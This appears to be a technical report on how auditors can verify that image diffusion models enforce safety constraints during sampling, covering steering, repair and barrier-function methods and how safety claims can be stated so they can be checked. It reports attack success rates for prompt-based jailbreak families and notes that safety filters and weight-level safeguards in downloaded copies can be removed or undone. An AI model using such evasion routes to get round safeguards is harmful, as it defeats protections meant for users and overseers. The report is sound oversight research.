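# Verifying from outside whether a diffusion model enforces its safety constraints during sampling

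## How a diffusion model makes an image and where safeguards can sit

A diffusion model is a generative model that turns random noise into an output through a series of denoising steps. The best-known, such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, make images, but the same procedure can produce text or a plan for a robot's movements. To keep such a model from producing harmful material, developers can screen the request, intervene in the denoising itself, or screen the finished picture. A safety rule that acts on the intermediate states of the denoising is called a *step constraint*. A company that uses one may want to tell regulators or customers that its model therefore produces no harmful images.

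The *provider* is the organisation that runs the model, and the *auditor* is the outside party that checks the provider's claims. The auditor can usually send requests and see the finished images, but an image contains no record of whether a rule acted on the steps that produced it.

### From noise to image

*Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes the standard way to train a diffusion model. Developers mix Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve) into a clean image and train a neural network to predict the noise from the mixture. A time index $t$ sets the amount of noise, from none at $t=0$ to so much at the last index, $T$, that practically nothing of the image is left.

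A network that can predict the noise also yields an estimate of the picture underneath, by subtraction. Write $x_t$ for the noisy state and $\hat\varepsilon$ for the predicted noise. The state is a weighted sum of picture and noise. The picture's weight, $a_t$, falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, and the noise's weight, $b_t$, rises so that $a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$. In this notation, the estimate of the clean image that Shirvani gives is

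$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat\varepsilon}{a_t}$$

Generation runs the other way, from noise to picture. The *sampler* is the procedure that runs the denoising steps, with its step count, noise schedule and guidance settings. It starts from pure noise $x_T$, runs the network, forms the estimate, and then mixes some noise back in, slightly less than before:

$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{b_{t-1}^2-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\varepsilon + \sigma_t z$$

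Here $z$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it the step adds. The loop repeats until no noise remains. The sequence of states from the initial noise to the finished output is the *trajectory*.

A safeguard can check the estimate $\hat{x}_0$ before the image is finished. A state halfway along the trajectory looks largely like static, so a classifier built for finished images works poorly on it. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a safety function to $\hat{x}_0$, the expected clean image, and uses the result to adjust the numerical form of the prompt during sampling.

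### Seeds, samplers and step counts

The software draws the initial noise from a random-number generator that starts from an integer, the *seed*. The same seed in the same software gives the same initial noise, but whether it also gives the same image depends on $\sigma_t$.

If $\sigma_t$ is zero, the sampler is deterministic once the initial noise is drawn. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduced the best-known sampler of this kind, DDIM. With the weights, prompt and settings fixed, its output depends only on the initial noise. *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) contrasts DDIM with the older DDPM sampler, which adds fresh noise during sampling and so produces different images from the same initial noise. To repeat a stochastic run, an auditor needs every random draw from that run, or the seed that generated them all.

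The number of steps is also a choice. The network learns to denoise at every noise level, so a sampler can skip most of them. Shirvani puts the resulting speed-up over DDPM at 10 to 50 times, with some loss of quality if the sampler skips too many. In the DDIM experiments, images made in 20 steps shared their main features with those made in 1,000 and differed mostly in detail. Later methods train a second network to do in one step what the first did in two, then repeat the process to halve the number of steps again, and some models go from noise to image in a single step. A rule that acts at each step can therefore act 1,000 times in one configuration and 20 times in another, and a one-step model has no intermediate state for it to act on.

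Many recent image systems use flow matching or the closely related rectified flow. Their networks predict a direction instead of the noise, and the sampler moves the state a short distance in that direction at each step. The difference hardly matters for verification, so this report uses "diffusion model" for both diffusion and flow models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* is a rectified-flow model with 32 billion parameters that anyone who accepts the licence can download. The sample code in its model card sets the seed to 42, the number of steps to 50 (with a comment that 28 can be a good trade-off) and the guidance scale to 4.

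### The prompt and the compressed image

The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At each step the sampler runs the network with the prompt and again with an empty one, then exaggerates the difference. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, write this as

$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon(\varnothing) + \eta\,\big(\varepsilon(p) - \varepsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

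where $p$ is the prompt, $\varnothing$ the empty prompt and $\eta$ the guidance scale. A higher scale ties the image more closely to the text and reduces variety. Yuan and colleagues also found that the prompt has most of its influence in the early steps and much less in the later ones. Two samplers with the same safety rule may therefore behave differently if one applies it from the start and the other only near the end.

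Most large systems denoise a compressed numerical representation of the image instead of its pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the process into this smaller *latent space*. An encoder network learns to compress pictures into it, and a *decoder* network learns to expand them again. In Shirvani's example, a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a 32 by 32 grid with four values at each point, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The sampler works entirely on the small grid, and the decoder turns the final grid into a picture. A step constraint in such a system therefore often acts on data that nobody could recognise by eye, while any harm lies in the decoded picture.

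### One request through a service

A provider can place safeguards at four points, and they differ in what they leave for a user to notice.

| Place | What the provider does there | What a user of the service notices | What remains in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Removes harmful pictures from the training set, or alters the weights to suppress a concept | A harmless or off-target image | The effect, until someone retrains the copy |
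| Prompt filter | Checks the request and refuses it before sampling begins | A refusal | Nothing, unless the user installs a filter |
| Sampling steps | Steers or corrects the intermediate states | An image, with no sign of the intervention | Nothing, unless the user runs the same sampler code |
| Output filter | Checks the finished image and withholds it | A refusal or an empty result | Nothing, unless the user installs a filter |

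A provider can build safeguards into the training data and weights before any request arrives. For FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs filtered sexual material out of the training data, then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that this fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions. The figures come from tests by Cinder, a firm the company engaged, and cover sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images. A provider cannot easily change the training data afterwards. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that retraining Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, with no guarantee of removing every problematic output.

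According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, when a user types a request into ChatGPT, a language model first checks it against policy and may refuse it. If the request passes, a separate monitoring model examines the text and any uploaded pictures and can stop generation. The image model then runs, and the monitor examines the result before the user sees it. OpenAI does not say in the card whether the image model is a diffusion model, but the order of the checks would be the same either way.

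Neither OpenAI nor Black Forest Labs lists a safeguard that acts during sampling. *When Safety Collides* (2026) describes two from the research literature. SLD steers the latent state away from harmful content, and SAFREE removes harmful meaning from the numerical form of the prompt. Both work without retraining the model, so they are easy to add or leave out.

### Why the sampling steps are hard to observe

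The most obvious obstacle is that the intermediate states are not kept by default. In the generation procedures that Shirvani describes, each step computes a new state from the previous one, and the program returns only the final state. A provider could save the earlier states, but generating an image doesn't require it.

The hosted FLUX service's error messages show whether the system flagged the input or the output, but not what happened during sampling. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* (2026) explains that "Request Moderated" means the system flagged the input before processing began, and "Content Moderated" means it flagged the output afterwards. The service returns an empty result in both cases.

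The other safeguards can also hide the failure or absence of a step constraint. OpenAI tested its whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. Across all categories, 77.0 percent of the prompts led to a safe image, the safeguards blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. For sexual content, the figures were 10.4, 89.1 and 0.52 percent. Sexual content had the lowest share of safe images, but its rate of visible failure was below average because the safeguards blocked so many prompts. The blocked share also doesn't show what the image model would have done, because OpenAI counts prompts blocked before generation together with those blocked after it.

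A made-up case shows how much an output filter can hide. Suppose that 1,000 hostile prompts yield 20 harmful images with a working step constraint and 200 without it, and that the output filter catches 95 percent of them. Users then see one harmful image in the first case and ten in the second. An auditor who sends 100 such prompts would see no harmful image about nine times in ten with the constraint on, and more than one time in three with it off. Over all 1,000 prompts, the filter would block 19 images with the constraint on and 190 with it off. An auditor can see this count if the service reports output blocks separately, as the FLUX service does, but the count is much less useful if a prompt filter refuses most of the test prompts first. And if the model never learned the harmful content, the results may look excellent even without a step constraint.

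Controlling the seed does not by itself let an auditor tell whether a service applies a safety rule during sampling. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]* describes a hosted version of the model that lets users adjust the number of steps and the guidance, and Cloudflare also documents an optional seed "for reproducible generation". But a deterministic sampler returns the same image for the same request and seed whether or not it includes a deterministic safety rule. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs to know what image the other would have produced, which requires either the weights and the sampler code or the provider's cooperation.

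### What happens to a downloaded copy

Many providers also publish their weights. Yuan and colleagues observe that safety filters for such models are often optional add-ons that users can easily disable after downloading the model. Black Forest Labs ships filters with FLUX.2-dev, and its licence requires deployers to use filters or manual review. The company says it "may approach" known deployers at random to check that they comply, but this contractual safeguard reaches only the deployers it knows about. NVIDIA's page for a smaller downloadable model in the same family, *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b*, advises users to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls themselves.

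Like a filter, a step constraint in the sampler code is not part of the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run them with an ordinary sampler and avoid the constraint. Copies do include safety changes made to the weights themselves, but users can undo those changes with little computing by training a small add-on file known as a LoRA. For one version of Stable Diffusion, this file takes up about 25 megabytes, compared with roughly 5 gigabytes for the full model. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its published evaluation could not directly measure resistance to this kind of modification, and that nobody can fully withdraw a model once copies are in circulation.

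A claim about a hosted service therefore does not cover copies of its weights. Likewise, an auditor who downloads the weights and tests them locally learns about the weights, but not which sampler and filters the provider runs around them.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a survey of technical tools for overseeing AI, lists the verification of safety measures after deployment as an unsolved problem. This includes verifying that the version in use is the one an auditor examined, and that the safety measures are in place at deployment. Even a sound audit can go out of date, because a modern AI service is a bundle of models and filters that changes over its lifetime. The survey's example of a safety measure is an output filter. An auditor can at least try to trigger an output filter with a bad request and see whether the service withholds the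 picture, whereas a service with a working step constraint returns an ordinary image for the same request.

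## What a constraint on the sampling steps guarantees

If a provider runs its step constraint exactly as written on every request, the type of constraint determines what is guaranteed about the images. Some constraints push the sampler away from harmful content. Others inspect the half-finished picture and try to repair it. The strictest kind computes a score at each step and corrects the state so that the score cannot end below zero. Only this kind has a proof covering each individual output, but the proof is about the score, which may not measure harm accurately.

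### Steering away from harmful content

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern for steering. Ordinary guidance pushes the predicted noise toward the prompt. SLD also runs the network with a description of unwanted content, and subtracts part of the push that this description would have given. Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, restate the formula. In the notation used earlier for guidance, it is

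$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon(\varnothing) + \eta\,\big(\varepsilon(p) - \varepsilon(\varnothing) - \mu\,(\varepsilon(s) - \varepsilon(\varnothing))\big)$$

where $s$ is the description of unwanted content and $\mu$ the strength of the subtraction. SLD sets the strength separately for each number in the latent grid:

$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min\big(1,\; c\,|\varepsilon(p)-\varepsilon(s)|\big) & \text{where } \varepsilon(p)-\varepsilon(s) < \lambda\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

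Here $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ a threshold. The idea is to subtract only where the prompt leads toward the unwanted content.

Yu and Moon trace SLD's failures to this second formula. The cap of 1 limits the correction however harmful the prompt is. The correction's strength also grows with the gap between the two predictions, so it is smallest when the prompt and the unwanted content lead to similar predictions. Yu and Moon tested SLD's four standard strength settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and averaged the verdicts of four image classifiers. On Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts, the share of images judged unsafe was 78.5 percent without SLD, 74.7 percent at the weakest setting and 33.8 percent at the strongest. The strongest setting also made harmless images worse, raising their FID, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 19.4 to 33.9.

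Kim and colleagues proposed a more principled version, the *safe denoiser*, in 2025. A noisy state could have come from many different training pictures, and the network's estimate of the clean image is in effect an average over all of them. Let $w$ be the probability that the state came from an unsafe picture. Then

$$\hat x_{\text{all}} = (1-w)\,\hat x_{\text{safe}} + w\,\hat x_{\text{unsafe}}$$

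and solving for the safe part gives

$$\hat x_{\text{safe}} = \hat x_{\text{all}} + \frac{w}{1-w}\,\big(\hat x_{\text{all}} - \hat x_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

For example, suppose that the safe estimate for one pixel is 0.2, the unsafe estimate is 1.0 and $w$ is 0.25. The network's average is then 0.4, and the formula gives back the safe estimate, 0.4 + ⅓ (0.4 − 1.0) = 0.2. With the exact values of $w$ and $\hat x_{\text{unsafe}}$, the sampler would behave as if the unsafe pictures had never been in the training set.

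Nobody has the exact values for this formula, as its extension to text shows. A text diffusion model starts from a row of masked words and fills in all positions over several passes, so its estimate is a table of word probabilities. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) apply the same formula to that table in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*. They estimate the unsafe part from about 500 to 1,000 example texts. Computing the multiplier $w/(1-w)$ would require a pass over the whole training set at every step, so they replace it with an adjustable constant times the average similarity between the current text and the examples. They also approximate the similarity, because the exact version gives an example no weight as soon as it differs from the generated text by one word, which would leave no examples within a few steps. In their main test, they apply the correction only in the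 first quarter of the run, because earlier work found that longer guidance can spoil the output.

The gains are correspondingly modest. On toxic prompts, the share of unsafe texts fell from 38.4 to 32.6 percent for one model and from 19.8 to 14.8 percent for another. On a third model, the success rate of one attack designed for text diffusion models fell from 43.6 to 29.0 percent, but that of another fell only from 64.3 to 62.8 percent. Yusuf and colleagues correctly write in their discussion of the method's limits that it "is not a safety certificate", but their introduction overstates the guarantee by describing the method as steering toward "provably safe regions".

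A side result from Yusuf and colleagues suggests that refusal rates can be a poor guide to a model's safety. On ordinary jailbreak prompts, one instruction-tuned model refused 87.4 percent of requests without the correction and 6.6 percent with it, yet the rate of harmful answers was nearly the same (4.6 percent without and 4.2 percent with). Automatic classifiers judged the responses, and Yusuf and colleagues caution that the classifiers may be sensitive to writing style.

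Newer steering methods do much better on images. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes an add-on (DSC) that corrects strongly, cautiously or not at all at each step, depending on the current state. The comparison uses three sets of adversarial prompts for nudity, again on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and includes SAFREE, which filters the numerical form of the prompt, and Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), another recent add-on.

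| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell: attacks that succeed | UnlearnDiff: attacks that succeed | MMA-Diffusion: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
| SLD | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| SLD with SGF | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% |
| SLD with DSC | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| SAFREE with SGF | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% |

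None of the reported attack success rates is zero, and the best result on one set of prompts is a poor predictor of results on another. For example, SAFREE with DSC let through 2.5 percent of the Ring-A-Bell attacks and 16.7 percent of the MMA-Diffusion attacks.

Better tuning may lower these numbers further, but steering by itself does not rule out any image. It adds a finite push to a prediction, and a stochastic sampler then adds Gaussian noise, which has some chance of moving the state anywhere, including back to where it was before the push. With a deterministic sampler, steering changes which image each initial noise produces, but nothing in the formulas prevents the new image from being harmful. None of these methods checks the state after the push and corrects it again if necessary. A provider that relies on steering can say that harmful images have become rarer, but it needs test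 results to say how rare.

### Checking and repairing the picture on the way

A provider can also check the picture before it is finished, as in *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026). At selected steps, the decoder turns the latent state into a picture, and a checking network estimates whether the picture shows nudity or violence, and where. If the network finds nothing, sampling continues. Otherwise, a second model repaints the suspicious area in five ways, and the checking network scores each version. The system writes the best acceptable version back into the latent state and continues sampling from there.

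The rule for accepting a repair determines what the system can promise. Each candidate $i$ gets a value

$$u_i = \max(0,\; S_i - S_0 - 0.01)\cdot B_i$$

provided that it also passes a minimum for image quality and another for faithfulness to the prompt; otherwise its value is zero. $S_i$ is the candidate's safety score, $S_0$ the score of the unrepaired picture and $B_i$ the network's confidence that the repair suppressed the harmful content. The system takes the candidate with the highest value, as long as that value is above zero.

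GuardPaint accepts a repair that scores as safer than the original picture, even if its safety score is still low. For example, if the original scores 0.20 and the best candidate 0.30, the system accepts the candidate. If no candidate qualifies, the system finishes the original picture, which it has just flagged as harmful. Dhoot and colleagues call this a "non-regression guard". It ensures that an accepted edit never lowers the checking network's safety score, but it doesn't prevent the system from returning a harmful picture. A provider could change the fallback to a refusal, but GuardPaint's purpose is to return a usable picture.

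The guarantee also depends on the checking network, because images it misses are not repaired. On held-out images, it recognised 78 percent of those labelled as nudity and 89 percent of those labelled as violence. These figures probably overstate its performance, since the labels came from another AI model and Dhoot and colleagues had already removed borderline images from the collection. The network detects only these two kinds of harm. The researchers note that it would not react to a demeaning stereotype, for example, however severe, and that an attacker who knows the network could design prompts to get past it.

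A recognisable picture usually emerges only after 70 to 80 percent of the sampling run, and each check that triggers a repair takes about 7 to 8 seconds on the older Stable Diffusion models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev. Dhoot and colleagues therefore recommend checking only the last two steps. In practice, this makes GuardPaint close to an output filter that can also repaint.

They tested it on five image models against five families of attack, all of which work only through the prompt. The table gives the attack success rates they highlight, as percentages of adversarial prompts.

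| Model | Attack | Without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA (a language model rewrites the request in innocent terms) | 8.25 | 1.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakPrompt (automated search for wordings that evade filters) | 7.00 | 1.79 |
| SDXL | MMA (replaces words but keeps the meaning) | 5.25 | 3.92 |
| FLUX.1-dev | SneakPrompt | 8.25 | 6.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev | MMA | 4.25 | 2.44 |

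With GuardPaint, the improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is about three quarters. The SDXL figure, which Dhoot and colleagues describe as "near zero", is a reduction of one quarter. On FLUX.1-dev, SneakPrompt succeeded only about 15 percent less often. Dhoot and colleagues observe that flow-matching models, including FLUX.1-dev, sometimes partly override an early repair in the remaining steps. All the figures without GuardPaint come from a published benchmark, not from their own runs, so differing test setups may explain part of each gap.

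### Keeping every step inside a limit

Hard constraints come from control engineering, where a *control barrier function* is a score that tells a controller how far a system is from a forbidden region. The designer writes a function $h$ that is zero or positive for acceptable states and negative for the rest. The states with $h(x) \ge 0$ form the *safe set*. For a robot that must stay out of a circle with centre $o$ and radius $R$, a suitable score is

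$$h(x) = \lVert x - o\rVert^2 - R^2$$

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to diffusion models that plan robot movements. Such a model turns noise into a list of waypoints. The initial random waypoints almost certainly run through obstacles, so the sampler has to move them out before the run ends. Forcing them out at once can leave some stuck against an obstacle, so the paper also offers two gentler versions, one of which starts with a loose limit and tightens it until it matches the real one at the last step. For the basic version, Xiao and colleagues prove that the waypoints end up in the safe set "with almost probability 1". The proof covers only the waypoints, so a robot could still clip an obstacle between two safe ones, and the paper leaves that problem to a separate controller.

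Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, turn the tightening limit into a general method with a proof for samplers that work in separate steps. Let $k$ count down from $K$ at the start to 0 at the end, and let $\Delta t$ be the length of a step as a fraction of the run. The sampler adds an allowance $r_k$ to the score:

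$$\tilde h_k = h(x_k) + r_k$$

The allowance must start large enough that $\tilde h_K$ is not negative, it must never grow, and it must be zero at the end. At each step the sampler then has to satisfy

$$\tilde h_{k-1} \ge (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,\tilde h_k$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant with $\alpha\,\Delta t \le 1$. The next value must be at least a fixed fraction of the current one.

To meet this condition, the sampler draws the random noise for the step and computes where the ordinary step would land. If the condition holds there, the sampler keeps that step. Otherwise, it adds the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. The result holds for every possible sequence of noise, not just on average, because the sampler generates its own noise and can compute the correction after drawing it. A controller in the physical world has to act before it can measure the next disturbance,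 such as a gust of wind.

The proof is by induction. The allowance is chosen so that $\tilde h_K \ge 0$ at the start. If $\tilde h_k \ge 0$ at some step, the next value is at least $(1-\alpha\,\Delta t)\,\tilde h_k$, which is not negative because $\alpha\,\Delta t \le 1$. So $\tilde h_k \ge 0$ at every step. The allowance is zero at the end, so $h(x_0) = \tilde h_0 \ge 0$ and the output lies in the safe set. The proof makes no assumption about the network, the prompt or the shape of the safe set.

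Suppose, for example, that a single brightness value starts at 1.5 and must end at or below 0.8. The score is $h(x) = 0.8 - x$, which is −0.7 at the start. Let the allowance fall from 0.8 to zero in four equal steps, so $\Delta t = 0.25$, and let $\alpha = 0.5$. Then $\tilde h$ starts at 0.1 and must keep at least 87.5% of its value at each step.

| | Allowance | Lowest permitted $\tilde h$ | Highest permitted brightness |
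|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 | 0.1 (actual) | 1.5 (actual) |
| After step 1 | 0.6 | 0.0875 | 1.3125 |
| After step 2 | 0.4 | 0.0766 | 1.1234 |
| After step 3 | 0.2 | 0.0670 | 0.9330 |
| After step 4 | 0 | 0.0586 | 0.7414 |

In the table, each step only just meets the condition. If the model proposes 1.40 in the first step, the sampler corrects it to 1.3125. If the model proposes 1.20, the sampler keeps it, and the next limit becomes 1.025 instead of 1.1234. The final limit of 0.7414 is stricter than the required 0.8 because the allowance started 0.1 higher than necessary. Any other starting value above 0.8 with the same margin leads to the same final limit.

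### What the experiments tested

Gadginmath and colleagues report 100 percent constraint satisfaction in all their experiments. These are the constraints that they tested:

| What the model generates | Constraint | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Paths of a chaotic system (the Lorenz equations) | Average departure from the equations stays within a tolerance | Constraint met; path close to the true solution |
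| Bedroom pictures | A patch of 50 by 70 pixels matches a picture of a window | Patch preserved with 50 and with 200 steps |
| Bedroom pictures | The patch matches either of two windows | One of the two appears, depending on the seed |
| Bedroom pictures | The lower third stays near a given colour | No violations |
| Movements of a robot arm that pushes a block | Average bend in the path stays below a limit | No violations in 100 episodes; 14 per episode on average without the constraint |

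The robot result is the most useful in practice. The constrained model did its task as well as the original and took 63 milliseconds per plan instead of 47. But none of these constraints covers harmful content or collisions. Gadginmath and colleagues explain that avoiding collisions would require a model of how the robot's actions change its position.

A result of "100 percent" also means less when the constraint is easy to meet. The colour test scored each pixel as 0.05 minus a weight times the squared colour difference. In the mildest version, the weight fell from 0.2 at the bottom of the picture to zero at the upper edge of the region, where any colour would pass.

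The paper's printed formula for the allowance in this test also doesn't match the theorem, because the allowance ends at a small positive margin instead of zero. This may be a misprint. If the code does the same, the theorem guarantees only that the score is no lower than minus the margin. With the paper's general setting of 0.1 for the margin, the permitted error would be 0.15 instead of 0.05. An auditor who reads the sampler code should therefore check the last value of the allowance first.

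Gadginmath and colleagues also switched the correction off partway through the run, using one seed and the window patch. With the correction off for the last 5 percent, the patch looked the same as with the correction always on. With it off for the last 30 percent, the fine lines in the window disappeared, and with it off for the last 90 percent, the whole window disappeared. The 5 percent result matters most for verification because the proof, which needs the condition at every step, no longer applied, and nobody could have told that from the picture.

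### Where the proof stops

The code in these experiments enforces only an approximation of the exact condition. The next score depends on the correction through the function $h$, and for most functions the sampler cannot solve for the correction directly. It therefore replaces $h$ with a linear approximation at the current state and solves for the correction using that. This difficulty does not arise in the brightness example, because its score is already linear.

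The straight-line approximation can fail when the score is curved. For example, the score $h(x) = 0.01 - x^2$ requires $x$ to end within 0.1 of zero. If $x$ is 0.5 and the rule requires a next score of at least zero, the straight line predicts a score of exactly zero at $x = 0.26$, but the real score there is −0.058, which violates the rule. The pixel and robot scores in the experiments are also a tolerance minus a sum of squares, and for such scores the straight line always overestimates the next value. Real samplers take smaller steps, which make the overestimate smaller but don't eliminate it.

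Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no uniform bound on how much these errors can add up to. For a stochastic sampler, halving the step size halves the error in each step but doubles the number of steps, so the total need not shrink. In the window test, the largest error they measured in a single step was between 5.81 and 22.69, depending on how the allowance declined. The tolerance for each pixel was 0.005. Large errors early in a run need not persist to the end, and the researchers saw no violations in the finished samples. But the theorem covers a rule that the code only approximates, so the evidence for the implemented method comes from those samples.

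A provider can close this gap with little computation by evaluating $h$ on the finished output and discarding anything below zero. An auditor who knows $h$ can run the same check on any output received in the form $h$ takes as input. The check shows whether the output is in the safe set, but not whether the sampler put it there.

Most large image systems denoise a compressed latent state, but the rule concerns the decoded picture. Gadginmath and colleagues tried the window constraint on Stable Diffusion 1.5, computing the score on the decoded picture at each step. A distinct region appeared in the right place, but it was blurred and off-colour, and it blended into its surroundings. They conclude that the certificate holds for the picture only up to the decoder's reconstruction error, because the decoder cannot be exactly reversed.

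Decoder errors may not fully explain the failure. If the exact condition had held for a score computed on the decoded picture, the picture would have passed by definition, whatever the decoder's flaws. The straight-line approximation is a likely cause, since a decoder is a large network whose output curves sharply. Decoder errors matter most when a provider writes the rule directly for the latent numbers. In either case, a proof about latent states is not enough to support a claim about pictures, so the finished picture must be checked too.

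The largest gap is between the score and the harm. A collision is easy to express because anyone can compute the distance to an obstacle and agree on it. A rule such as "no sexual image of a real person" is harder, because the score would have to turn negative when the image is sexual and the person in it exists. One of two almost identical faces may belong to a real person while the other belongs to no one, and no function of the pixels alone can determine which is which.

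The obvious substitute is a trained classifier. Gadginmath and colleagues tried several, including scores from CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text, and report that the attempts failed "on several occasions". The classifiers sometimes rated unsafe pictures as clearly safe, so the condition held without any correction and the sampler produced the unsafe picture. The theorem was still true in those runs, but it didn't prevent the harm. The method also needs the score to change smoothly, with a clear slope at the edge of the safe set, because the sampler uses the slope to choose the direction of its correction. How an auditor can test whether a score captures the harm is a separate question, and usually the harder one for image content.

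### When a constraint changes nothing

Many of these methods are designed to leave harmless pictures alone. The barrier method applies no correction if the ordinary step already meets its condition. GuardPaint lets the run continue if the checking network finds nothing. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, build the same behaviour into steering. Their method estimates from the network's own noise predictions how strongly an unwanted concept is present, and compares the estimate $P$ with a threshold $\tau$:

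$$\hat\varepsilon = \begin{cases}\varepsilon(p) & \text{if } P \le \tau\\[2pt] \varepsilon(p) - \omega\,\big(\varepsilon(s)-\varepsilon(\varnothing)\big) & \text{if } P > \tau\end{cases}$$

The strength $\omega$ grows in proportion to the excess $P - \tau$. When $P$ is below the threshold $\tau$, the sampler takes the same step as an unprotected sampler.

Some constraints also change samples that were already acceptable. At its strongest setting, SLD visibly changes harmless pictures (see the FID figures above) because it also applies its subtraction to parts of the picture unrelated to the unwanted content. The barrier method can also act on acceptable states if they approach the limit quickly. With the settings of the brightness example and no allowance, a value of 0.3 can rise to at most 0.3625 in one step, even though any value up to 0.8 would be acceptable.

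For a well-behaved constraint and an ordinary prompt, the correction is zero at every sampling step. With a deterministic sampler and the same seed, the protected and unprotected systems then return identical images. Even an auditor who has the weights and can generate the unprotected version for comparison could not tell from any number of these pairs whether the constraint is enforced. To see the constraint act, the auditor has to find requests for which the unprotected sampler would cross the limit. For harmful content, those are the requests that a prompt filter is meant to block and that the law may forbid the auditor to make.

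## Stating the safety claim so that it can be checked

A provider that promises "our model does not produce harmful images" leaves open which system it means, who decides what is harmful and how often the promise may fail. If an auditor finds a harmful image, the provider can reply that it came from an older server, or that a reasonable person would not call it harmful. No test can settle whether the promise was kept until the provider specifies all three.

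"The model" rarely refers to a single system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list what a developer may run alongside its main product, including preview builds for partners, versions fine-tuned for single customers and internal tools with broader permissions. An auditor can correctly find that the main product is well controlled and still miss a riskier version. Even with identical weights, a relaxed filter threshold or a new routing rule for some users can change what the service returns.

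The meaning of "harmful" depends on who or what judges the images. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) generated five images for each of 1,000 explicit prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and ran two widely used nudity detectors on them.

| Detector | Images flagged | Prompts with at least one flagged image in five |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 24.3% | 52.4% |
| SD-Checker | 54.2% | 81.5% |

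All four figures describe the same model with the same settings. An auditor can't convert one column into the other. If each image independently had a 24.3 percent chance of being flagged, about 75 percent of prompts would yield at least one flagged image in five. The real figure is lower because some prompts produce flagged images much more often than others.

### Four claims instead of one

The provider's promise combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

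- The *specification claim* is that an output which satisfies the step constraint is not harmful.
- The *enforcement claim* is that the sampler code keeps every trajectory within the step constraint.
- The *deployment claim* is that the live service runs that code and those weights on every request.
- The *rate claim* is that harmful outputs occur less often than a stated frequency under stated use.

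A steering method does not define a safe set, so a provider that relies on one cannot make a specification claim. The provider can make only a weaker enforcement claim, that the code applies a stated correction at stated steps, and its case depends mainly on the rate claim.

Each of the four claims except the rate claim can fail while the others hold. If the specification, enforcement and deployment claims all hold without exception, the service never returns a harmful image, so the rate claim holds too. A judge that raises false alarms can still make it look as if the rate claim alone had failed.

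Choi and Yoon (2026) acknowledge in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* that their safeguard cannot remove violence when it uses a nudity score. Suppose a provider enforces a nudity score perfectly on every request, but the provider's definition of harm includes violence. The specification claim then fails, because a picture of a stabbing satisfies the constraint and is harmful. The rate claim still holds if such pictures are rarer than the stated frequency.

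The enforcement claim can fail on its own if a sampler uses the barrier method but its allowance ends slightly above zero, as in the printed formula for the colour test described earlier. Some outputs then end just outside the safe set, but they are still harmless if the provider set the limit with a safety margin.

For the deployment claim, *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) studies a provider that passes certification with one image generator and then silently switches to a cheaper one. The auditor's findings remain true of the *certified system*, meaning the exact weights, sampler and settings the auditor examined, but the service no longer runs that system. The rate claim still holds after the switch if the cheaper model never learned to draw the harmful content.

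How much failure the rate claim can absorb is a matter of addition. Let $d$ be the share of requests that some other system serves, $e$ the share that the certified system serves with an output that violates the constraint, and $s$ the share that it serves with an output that satisfies the constraint and is harmful anyway. The share of harmful outputs, $h$, then obeys

$$h \le d + e + s$$

Suppose that 1 percent of requests reach an old server, 0.1 percent end in a violation and 0.4 percent satisfy the constraint but are harmful. Then at most 1.5 percent of outputs are harmful. A provider that has promised fewer than 1 harmful output in 100 can't use this bound to support its promise, even though its sampler works well. It has to fix the routing or measure the rate of harmful outputs directly. The shares also depend on who is using the service. If attackers learn that the old server has no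 constraint, they will send their requests there, and $d$ will rise even if the provider changes nothing.

If the promised rate of harmful images is zero, a single harmful image that satisfies the constraint refutes both the specification claim and the rate claim.

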